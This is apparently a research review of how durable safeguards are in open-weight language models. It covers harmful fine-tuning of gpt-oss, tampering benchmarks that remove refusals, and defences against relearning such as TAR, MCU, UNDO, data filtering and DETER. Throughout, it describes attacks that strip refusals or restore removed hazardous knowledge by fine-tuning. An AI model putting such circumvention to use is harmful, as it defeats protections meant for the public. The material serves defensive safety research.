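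They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including those from *The WMDP Benchmark*. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a hidden string by exploiting weaknesses in a program or system.

Wallace and colleagues compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

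The retrained gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3. In biology it was slightly ahead of the other open-weight models, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of risk but would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The researchers did not retrain the other open-weight models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous in the comparison. But their training sets were small and their tools fairly simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

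OpenAI based its case for release on the model's limited capabilities, not on the safeguards in its weights. Wallace and colleagues assumed that an attacker would remove the refusals and asked what the model could do without them. The release looked acceptable because even then the model would not add much danger.

That reasoning is harder to apply to newer models, because the best open-weight models are no longer weaker than o3. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, about level with o3 given the uncertainty in the scores, and Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 in April. The index measures general capability, so these scores don't show that either Kimi model is dangerous in biology. Wallace and colleagues expected this problem and wrote that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.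 Safe release would then probably need new methods, they wrote, such as ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning.

### Benefits and added risk

Open weights have large benefits, and much of the research on removing harm depends on them, including the Harry Potter and RMU experiments. Casper and colleagues add that DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. They also argue that open models encourage innovation and keep control of AI from concentrating in a few companies.

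Open release also offers lower prices and more independence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model scores three points below the closed leader at 60% of the price. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Mozilla campaigns for openness, so it has a reason to present the best case, but these benefits are real and would be lost if open release were banned.

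The risk to weigh against these benefits is the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools already pose. Someone planning an attack may be able to use another open model, jailbreak a closed one or search the web. If an equally capable model is already available for download, keeping a new one closed prevents little harm. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much marginal risk open models add.

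How much removal can achieve depends on what other developers release. If one developer carefully removes hazardous biology knowledge from its model and a competitor publishes an equally capable model that still has it, an attacker will download the competitor's. Removal therefore does the most good when the model would otherwise be the most dangerous one available, or when most developers do it.

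Marginal risk can also mislead when releases come one after another. Suppose ten developers each release a model that scores two points higher than the previous one on a test of dangerous abilities. Each can truthfully say that its model adds little, but together they have raised the best available score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

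### What developers do in practice

Casper and colleagues think external safety tools are worth releasing alongside open weights, even though users can trivially disable them. Alibaba (Qwen3Guard), IBM (Granite Guardian) and NVIDIA (NemoGuard) already publish such tools.

The review also looked at what developers report about safeguards that are harder to remove. It covered ten language-model families released in 2025, one from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face. Six of the ten technical reports mentioned selecting training data for safety. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI, with gpt-oss, reported testing what happens after harmful fine-tuning.

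Developers may use methods they don't report, so these counts don't measure actual practice. Still, they suggest that interest in durable safeguards has come mostly from researchers and has had much less effect on the most popular models. Casper and colleagues point to weak incentives, since developing these safeguards costs money and any safeguard will withstand only a limited amount of modification. Meanwhile, people have published thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

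### Law and policy in the United States

Federal policy on open-weight models shifted several times in the summer of 2026, and the reported plans concerned testing before release. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that allows the government to examine certain models up to 30 days before they come out. On August 4, the White House presented AI companies with a voluntary testing framework. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would exempt open models.

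Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the framework applied to closed American models with the most advanced cybersecurity and hacking abilities, though the government might review open-weight models later if their abilities improved sharply. Nine days after the presentation, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models. According to Mozilla, Washington also debated a ban that summer and decided against it.

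CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore can't check how it treats modified models, which matters because a test of the released version can miss what the model will do after fine-tuning. A useful test of an open-weight model would have to include an attempt to retrain it, as OpenAI's study did.

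Export controls face the same difficulty as recalls. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, so export controls can reduce the risk only at certain chokepoints.

Existing liability law may put more direct pressure on developers. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that developers have a duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. If malicious users can easily adapt a model to cause critical harm, its developer might have failed in that duty and could be liable. This argument comes from computer scientists, not a court. If courts accepted it, developers would have a financial reason to find out how much fine-tuning their safeguards can withstand.

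## Does removal survive further training of a released model?

Removal usually doesn't survive further training. Tamirisa and colleagues used RMU, an unlearning method, to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Meta's Llama 3 8B, and the model's accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions fell from 70.5% to 31.2%. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model in 26 different ways, mostly for 500 steps, and its accuracy rose to an average of 64.9%. Since 2024, researchers have explained much of why this happens and proposed several ways to slow it.

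### Why relearning can be fast

A small change to the weights can restore a model's knowledge of a subject if unlearning has only redirected how the model expresses it, but a model that has lost the knowledge has to learn it again.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared the two cases directly. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, treating Korean as the knowledge to remove, and trained another model with the same design on only the English. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its next-token probabilities almost exactly matched those of the English-only model in both languages, which is the best result unlearning can achieve when judged by output.

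Lee and colleagues then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model learned it quickly, much faster than the English-only model. A third model, which started from random weights and learned only by imitating the English-only model, was about as slow as that model. All three had behaved almost identically before the Korean training, so the bilingual model must have learned faster because of something left in its weights.

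Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of what unlearning leaves behind. They computed the principal components of a model's representations of the forget set, which are directions ranked by how much the representations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Ordinary unlearning mostly moves the representations along the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but much less of the movement along minor components.

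Their approximate formula for the share of the change that relearning reverses along component k is

recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T)

where σ_k² is the variance along the component, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. Suppose a dominant component has 100 times the variance of a minor one. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the dominant component, it has reversed only about 2% along the minor one. The formula treats training as a linear process, which it isn't, so it explains the pattern better than it predicts any particular case.

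Dominant components capture what many texts have in common, so training on a few hazardous texts also pushes the representations of all the others back towards where they were before the removal.

### A test for hidden knowledge

When fine-tuning restores an unlearned model's old score, it may have taught the model the answers again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that rules this out. They make the model unlearn a set of independent facts, fine-tune it on some of them, and measure its accuracy on the rest.

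One of their datasets contains twentieth-century events and their dates. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help to guess the year of an unrelated one. So if fine-tuning on some dates improves the model's accuracy on others, those other dates must still have been in the weights. If accuracy stays at chance, the information may be gone, though a different test might find it.

Deeb and Roger found that, for facts models had learned in pre-training, fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. A model that scored 64% before unlearning would return to about 56%. They also warn that unlearning can look more robust than it is when researchers teach a model new facts by fine-tuning and then remove them. Some popular benchmarks test unlearning this way, but models learn hazardous knowledge mostly in pre-training.

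Low recovery after fine-tuning doesn't always mean that unlearning worked. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) sorts unlearned models by how unlearning affected them, then fine-tunes them all with the same budget. Unlearning had made real changes to 14 of the 16 models that recovered more than 5 percentage points, without breaking them. Models that unlearning had barely changed recovered almost nothing because they still had nearly all of the hazardous knowledge. Three versions of Llama 3.1 8B that unlearning had broken recovered at most 1.2 points. Low recovery is therefore evidence of lasting removal only if the model had lost the hazardous knowledge and still worked otherwise.

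Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed research up to mid-2026 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and concluded that none of the three main families of gradient-based unlearning methods produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the data it was meant to forget.

### TAR: training against simulated attacks

If an ordinary safeguard fails under fine-tuning, a developer can include fine-tuning in the training of the safeguard. TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, does this with one training loop inside another:

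1. The developer starts with an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, TAR trains the model to turn its representations of the forget set into random noise, much as RMU does.
2. In the inner loop, the program plays the attacker. It takes the current model and fine-tunes it on hazardous texts for up to 64 steps.
3. At several points along this attack, the program measures how well the safeguard is holding and computes which change to the weights would make it hold better.
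4. In the outer loop, the program goes back to the weights from before the attack and applies those changes to them, together with a change that preserves ordinary ability.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4, 750 times in the experiments on hazardous knowledge.

The objective is to find weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and E is the average over different attacks. L_TR is low when the safeguard still holds after the attack. L_retain is low when the model predicts harmless text well and represents it as it did before this training. The two λ values weight these losses, and for biosecurity they were 4 for tamper resistance and 1 for ordinary ability.

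Calculating exactly how each starting weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would take far too much computation. TAR instead estimates which change would help after the attack and applies it to the original weight. Suppose an attack moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.58, and the safeguard would hold better if the attacked weight were 0.01 lower. TAR then lowers the original weight by 0.01, to 0.49.

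For L_TR, Tamirisa and colleagues chose to maximise the entropy of the model's predictions, which is highest when the model gives every token the same probability. This kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack. They had first tried maximising the attacker's training loss, but the model learned to make that loss explode for the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

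### What TAR achieved and what it cost

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with 26 fine-tuning attacks for biosecurity and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity. The attacks ran for 500 steps by default, about eight times as long as the attacks used in TAR's training, and some ran for 1,000. The general knowledge score in the table is accuracy on the MMLU subjects unrelated to the hazard.

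| Subject | Safeguard | General knowledge | Hazardous knowledge before attacks | After attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | None | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
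| | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

TAR kept hazardous knowledge scores fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing, while RMU lost most of its effect. But TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 points on average, which is a lot for a developer to give up. Part of this drop comes from the initial safeguard, which alone reduced the general score in the biosecurity experiment from 67.3% to 59.7%. The training against attacks lowered it by another five points.

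A developer can choose a milder setting. With λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, general knowledge in the biosecurity experiment was 62.5%, and hazardous knowledge after the attacks was 39.9%. The stronger setting lowered hazardous knowledge by another 4.7 points but also lowered general knowledge by 7.8 points.

TAR works best against attacks like the ones used in its training. One type of attack broke early versions, raising biosecurity accuracy to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of that attack to the training, accuracy after the full-length attack was only 29.7%. Attackers can still look for weaknesses that developers haven't found and fixed in this way.

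TAR can also harm honest users. When it withstands an attack, the attacked model usually loses much of its general ability too. A hospital that fine-tunes the model on its own documents could get the same result if some of them resemble the forget set. Fine-tuning on an unrelated subject worked well. Training on economics texts raised the biosecurity model's score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazardous-knowledge score rose by only two points.

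TAR did much less to protect refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues used it to train a model to refuse harmful requests, then tested the model against five fine-tuning attacks. After the attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### How much depends on the test

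*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* presents case studies in which measured protection depended heavily on the evaluation settings, so safeguards could easily look more durable than they were.

Tamirisa and colleagues replied in an updated version of their paper, the source of the figures above, and reported two faults in their original work. First, the harmless texts used to preserve ordinary ability contained a lot of hazardous material, which left the model vulnerable to plain prompting. New models trained on cleaned data did not have this weakness. Second, a software bug made the test attacks present texts in orders already used in the model's training. After they fixed the bug, protection at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the texts, but at 500 steps it was consistent in nearly all the attacks.

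The evidence for TAR supports resistance to several hundred steps of fine-tuning, which fits a wider pattern. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best result that other researchers have confirmed is several hundred. They also note that few shared tools exist for this kind of testing.

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, built such a tool and used it on 21 open-weight models. It measures refusals, not hazardous knowledge. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with 40 settings for each kind. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, some tampered models looked dangerous because they complied with every request, although they were no longer capable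 enough to be much help.

Hossain and colleagues scored answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether they were compliant, specific and convincing. Each of the 21 models scored at least 0.74 under at least one form of tampering. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, including TAR. TAR had already protected refusals poorly in its developers' own tests, so this result doesn't settle how well it protects against relearning hazardous knowledge. It does suggest that a defence needs testing under many attack settings before anyone relies on it.

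### Making the harmful loss flat

TAR resists fine-tuning by keeping the attacker's loss on a high plateau, where small changes to the weights have little effect on it. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, November 2026) presents BECON, a method that aims for such a plateau directly.

If L is the loss on harmful data and g is its gradient, the best small step of length ρ changes the loss to about

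L(θ) − ρ‖g‖

The attacker gains ρ‖g‖ from that step. BECON trains the model to make this gain small, so the harmful loss is nearly flat around the released weights. The loss can be flat and still high, meaning the model is very bad at the harmful task.

BECON also changes how the harmful loss curves, making it resemble a long valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. The attacker has to take small steps to avoid overshooting on the steep sides, so progress along the floor is slow. The condition number κ measures this as the ratio of the steepest curvature to the gentlest. In the textbook case of a bowl-shaped loss, each step is guaranteed to multiply the squared distance to the optimum by at most 1 − 1/κ. If κ is 1,000, 61% of the squared distance could still remain after 500 steps under this guarantee.

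Earlier work tried to protect models by making κ large. Nguyen and colleagues object that the formula only sets a maximum on how long training can take. Training may be much faster than that, particularly where the loss is steep, so they argue that a defence also needs the plateau.

The BECON paper reports that unlearned models resisted relearning better after the method was applied, and that they largely kept their general ability and could still be fine-tuned for harmless tasks. But the mathematics assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which language models don't have. A loss that is flat near the released weights may also be steep further away.

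### Unlearning along minor components

If relearning mostly reverses changes along dominant components, a developer could try to put the changes elsewhere. Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which Xiao and colleagues introduced in May 2026, does this by removing the dominant part of each representation before computing the unlearning loss:

P(h) = h − Σ_k ⟨h, v_k⟩ v_k

Here h is the representation of a token. The vectors v_k are the average direction of the representations and their top principal components, and ⟨h, v_k⟩ is the amount of h that lies along v_k. P(h) is what remains of h, and it contains only the minor components. When MCU is combined with RMU, for example, the loss pushes P(h), rather than h, towards the random target, so the changes that relearning reverses most easily no longer reduce the loss.

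Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's test, with 80% of the facts used for relearning and 20% held out. The table gives accuracy on the held-out facts after unlearning and after relearning. MLP Breaking, an unlearning method, trains parts of the network so that their outputs on hazardous texts are unrelated to the original ones. CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), an earlier technique, removes dominant components from the gradients.

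| Llama 3.1 8B | Biosecurity | MMLU | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | 65.1 | 57.6 | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8 | 45.5 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 52.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 → 58.8 | 58.7 | 27.3 → 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.1 → 57.5 | 60.3 | 26.0 → 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 64.8 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 → 26.4 | 64.5 | 25.9 → 31.6 | 64.7 |

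The best combination scores close to chance on biosecurity after relearning and loses less than one point on MMLU. On these figures, it loses far less general ability than TAR, though the two papers used different attacks and slightly different models.

Most of the improvement comes from CIR. MCU alone lowered biosecurity accuracy after relearning by only 1.3 points. But CIR also steers unlearning away from the dominant components, so its success supports the same explanation. In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of random directions instead of the dominant ones, and cybersecurity accuracy after relearning was 37.6%, about the same as without MCU.

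The result also depends on how many directions MCU removes. With two removed, biosecurity accuracy after relearning was 36.7%, a worse result than with CIR alone, but with four removed it was 24.3%. Xiao and colleagues focused on relearning and left jailbreak prompts for later work.

### Copying the model without its hidden knowledge

Lee and colleagues drew a different lesson from their experiment with Korean. The model that had started from random weights and learned only from another model's outputs was slow to relearn. In this kind of training, called distillation, the model that learns is the student and the model that produces the outputs is the teacher. If an unlearned teacher's hidden knowledge never appears in its outputs, the student cannot learn it.

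Students distilled from teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning relearned the forget set much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen it. The benefit depends on how well the teacher unlearned. In an arithmetic test where the aim was to forget multiplication and division, distillation helped less when the teacher had forgotten less and had also lost more of its addition and subtraction.

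Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a version that resets the model only partly. They call it UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. After ordinary unlearning, it damages the weights:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to erase. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20, plus a little noise. UNDO then repairs the damaged model by training it to match the outputs of the unlearned one. A larger α slows relearning but requires a longer repair.

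At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as a model retrained from scratch without the forget set, and it used 60 to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas retraining requires finding every unwanted text. For a large model, 60% of the cost of training is still a huge sum. The method makes most sense for developers who already plan to distil a model, as many do to get a smaller one that is cheaper to run. They would only have to unlearn the hazardous knowledge in the teacher first.

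These results come from small models and artificial tasks. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on hazardous knowledge in Gemma 2 2B, using a mild setting of α = 0.25, and tested it against seven kinds of attack. It slowed relearning in both biosecurity and cybersecurity, but MMLU fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general performance. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. That's plausible, but testing it would require paying for a longer repair.

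### Unlearning again after fine-tuning

A developer who keeps control of the weights has an easier option, which is to let fine-tuning undo the removal and then repeat it. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, introduced a method in February 2026 that makes this cheap. It is called K-FADE, and its basic step is

θ_new = θ + η · G⁻¹ · ∇L_forget(θ)

The gradient ∇L_forget points in the direction that makes the forget set less probable, and η is the step size. The matrix G estimates how much a change to the weights in any direction would alter the model's predictions on the retain set. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the update most in the directions that would change those predictions most.

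On Zephyr-7B, eight such steps lowered biosecurity accuracy from 64.3% to 30.1% and MMLU from 58.4% to 57.2%, about the same as RMU. K-FADE changed the model's output on ordinary requests less than RMU did, with an average KL divergence from the original model of 0.029 per token on 30,000 everyday instructions, compared with 0.053 for RMU.

Full fine-tuning undid the removal, restoring nearly all of the biosecurity accuracy after 200 steps of training on related texts. Models treated with RMU or ELM, another removal method, returned to their original scores even after training on Wikipedia articles. K-FADE held up better under the Wikipedia training, but McKinney and colleagues state that it does not protect open-weight models effectively.

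The update can be used again, however. McKinney and colleagues save the difference between the unlearned and original weights and add it to the fine-tuned model:

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + (θ_unlearned − θ_original)

Reapplying the saved weight change from unlearning is another use of task arithmetic. If unlearning lowers a weight from 0.50 to 0.44 and fine-tuning then raises it to 0.47, adding the saved change of −0.06 gives 0.41. Biosecurity accuracy fell again after this step, even in models that had been fine-tuned on part of the forget set. The updates from RMU and ELM worked less well when McKinney and colleagues reapplied them this way.

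Adding a saved unlearning update after fine-tuning helps a company that fine-tunes models for its customers on its own servers. A customer sends in training data, and the company fine-tunes the model and adds the update before the customer can use the model. The customer never holds the weights, so they cannot skip the update. Adding it takes one addition per weight, so the company can do it for every customer without running the unlearning again.

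A developer who publishes the weights cannot apply the update after fine-tuning, because whoever downloads the model does that training. Anyone fine-tuning the model to recover the hazardous knowledge would leave the update out.

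## Does keeping knowledge out of training protect better than removing it?

Keeping specialist knowledge out of training usually protects better than removing it afterward, although estimates of how much more fine-tuning an attacker needs range from 1.5 times as much to more than ten times as much. Unlearning has to remove everything a model knows about a subject, and relearning tests show that it usually leaves some of that knowledge behind. A model that never read about the subject has no knowledge of it to recover, so an attacker has to teach it from the start, just as Lee and colleagues' English-only model had to learn Korean from the start.

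The simplest way to keep knowledge out is data filtering, which means deleting texts about the subject before pre-training begins.

### Deep Ignorance: filtering the training text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without texts related to biological threats. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program checks each document against a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from the research papers in the WMDP biosecurity forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. About 92% of documents pass this way.
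2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it scores above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold very low, because they preferred deleting harmless texts to missing hazardous ones.

Building and running both stages used 0.83% as much computing as training one model. The strictest version skips the classifier and deletes everything the blocklist flags, which is 8.4% of the pre-training documents. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

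Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more science and more question-and-answer examples. The filtered models trained on the same number of tokens as the unfiltered one, so filtering did not reduce the amount of training.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that many WMDP questions can be answered from the options alone. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, and three other language models could all pick the right option for 405 of the 1,273 biosecurity questions without seeing the question. The researchers dropped those 405 and ran a second test, which doesn't show the model a list of options and instead compares the probability it assigns to each answer separately. Guessing also scores 25% on this test.

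| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Blocklist only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added in the second phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |

The filtered models were at chance when they could not compare the options. Their higher multiple-choice scores may come partly from clues that remained in the options. General ability hardly changed. The average over MMLU and three tests of reading and common sense was 56.1% without a filter and between 55.5% and 57.9% for the filtered models in the table.

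### 10,000 steps of fine-tuning

The researchers then attacked their filtered models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. They also attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a model so that its representations of harmful text become unrelated to the original ones. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as the circuit-broken models. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models knowledge of biological threats.

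O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of the comparison because it takes a lot of compute and other researchers had found it fragile. The study therefore doesn't show how filtering compares with a safeguard trained specifically to resist fine-tuning.

An attack of 10,000 steps is also modest, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors and using about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the model's training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think good training text may be the real obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That argument is stronger for secret or scattered information than for this test, which took its hazardous papers from PubMed, a public database of medical research.

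### What filtering missed, and what helped

A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and put a research abstract containing the answer in each prompt. The filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Models with circuit breaking did badly even though the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes text on these topics, wherever the text comes from.

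Combining filtering and circuit breaking protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. Models with both better resisted prompts that contained worked examples and attacks on the values inside the network. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

Teaching the model false information did not help. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, subtle in one version and drastic in another, and added the results to the second phase of training. The models seemed slightly slower to learn the real material afterwards, but their biosecurity scores often went up. One possible reason is that even false biology papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. The errors also varied from paper to paper, so they probably didn't teach the models a consistent false belief.

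### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents wastes harmless text. An article about growing vegetables might mention salmonella in one sentence, and a document filter has to keep or delete the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because their models (61 million to 1.8 billion parameters) were too small to show dangerous abilities. They aimed to keep the models from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology.

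A small classifier marks the medical tokens. The milder version of the method, loss masking, keeps these tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The stronger version replaces them with a placeholder.

For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. The effect of filtering also grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth as much compute to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model trained with placeholders, and about one thirtieth as much to match the document-filtered model. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

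Filtering depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold to delete more data, but then the language model also gets worse at everything else.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Another approach trains the model on the hazardous texts but tries to confine what it learns from them to weights that the developer can delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved some of the weights in each layer, a small part, for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, the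 researchers switched those weights off, so the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

SGTM is less sensitive to missed labels than filtering is. Once the reserved parts specialise in a subject, unlabelled texts on that subject mostly change those parts too. Shilov and colleagues measured this by trying to remove Spanish from a smaller model. Its training included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, but after deletion its Spanish was only about as good as an ordinary model's would be after training on 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of that amount. However, SGTM slowed the learning of everything else, which in the Wikipedia experiment was equivalent to needing 5 or 6% more computing.

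Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each subject, such as virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible models, because the developer can keep or remove each subject's modules. Data filtering would require a separate training run for each model. GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

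When half of the training text had no labels, GRAM did better than filtering. With its modules removed, the GRAM model predicted text on the missing subjects about as well as an ordinary model that was 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for the filtered model. Neither figure can get close to zero, because a model that knows general English can already predict much of a virology paper.

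With GRAM, a developer could delete the hazardous modules before publishing the weights. This makes GRAM safer to release than an unlearning method such as UUE, where deleting the added parts brings the hazardous knowledge back.

### DETER: suppressing a subject during training

Filtering only removes texts, and a model can still learn something about medicine from those that remain. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use some of the removed texts to push the model away from the subject during training. They too use medicine as the stand-in.

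A classifier ranks the training documents by medical content, and the developer deletes the top ones until they make up 20% of all tokens. The most medical quarter of this deleted text becomes the suppression set. Training then alternates between two kinds of step. Leaving out some scaling by the optimiser, the program that turns gradients into weight changes, they are

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η · ∇L(filtered text)

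suppression step: θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L(medical text)

L is the error in predicting the next token, η is the step size, and c sets the strength of the suppression. An ordinary step makes the filtered text more probable, and a suppression step makes the medical text less probable. One suppression step follows every 50 ordinary steps, with c = 3 for the largest model and c = 5 for the others.

The suppression step is gradient ascent, which wrecked finished models in earlier unlearning experiments. It does much less harm here, perhaps because the ordinary steps keep reinforcing everything else. Glarou and Jaggi tried six more elaborate ways to suppress medicine on their smallest model, and gradient ascent gave the best balance between resistance and general ability.

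An optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients, and DETER's results depended heavily on keeping separate averages for its two kinds of step. With shared averages, suppression looked far stronger at the end of training, but almost all of the extra suppression disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing the averages also made the model much worse at biology.

To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million tokens this took. RMU here means unlearning applied to the model whose training documents had already been filtered.

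| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At about 1 billion parameters, DETER took 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as filtering alone. Its advantage grew with each increase in model size, while RMU's hardly changed. With DETER, the model predicted ordinary text about as well as the unfiltered model did. Its performance on biology fell somewhat more than with document filtering, but less than with token filtering.

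Two million tokens, however, is only 0.01% of what the largest model read in training, so this is far from enough to stop a determined attacker. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to about 16 million tokens and tested the model on medical questions, DETER still protected better than document filtering, but token filtering had caught up. Nobody has yet tried DETER on top of token filtering, which seems the obvious next step.

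### Why the estimates differ so much

Document filtering withstood 300 million tokens of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* but only 100,000 in the DETER experiments. Its advantage over unlearning also varies. Rathi and Radford found that overcoming document filtering took only 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as overcoming RMU, although overcoming their strongest token filter took 13 times as many. In the Wikipedia experiment, RMU failed after 13 million tokens, document filtering after 85 to 92 million, and SGTM after 92 million.

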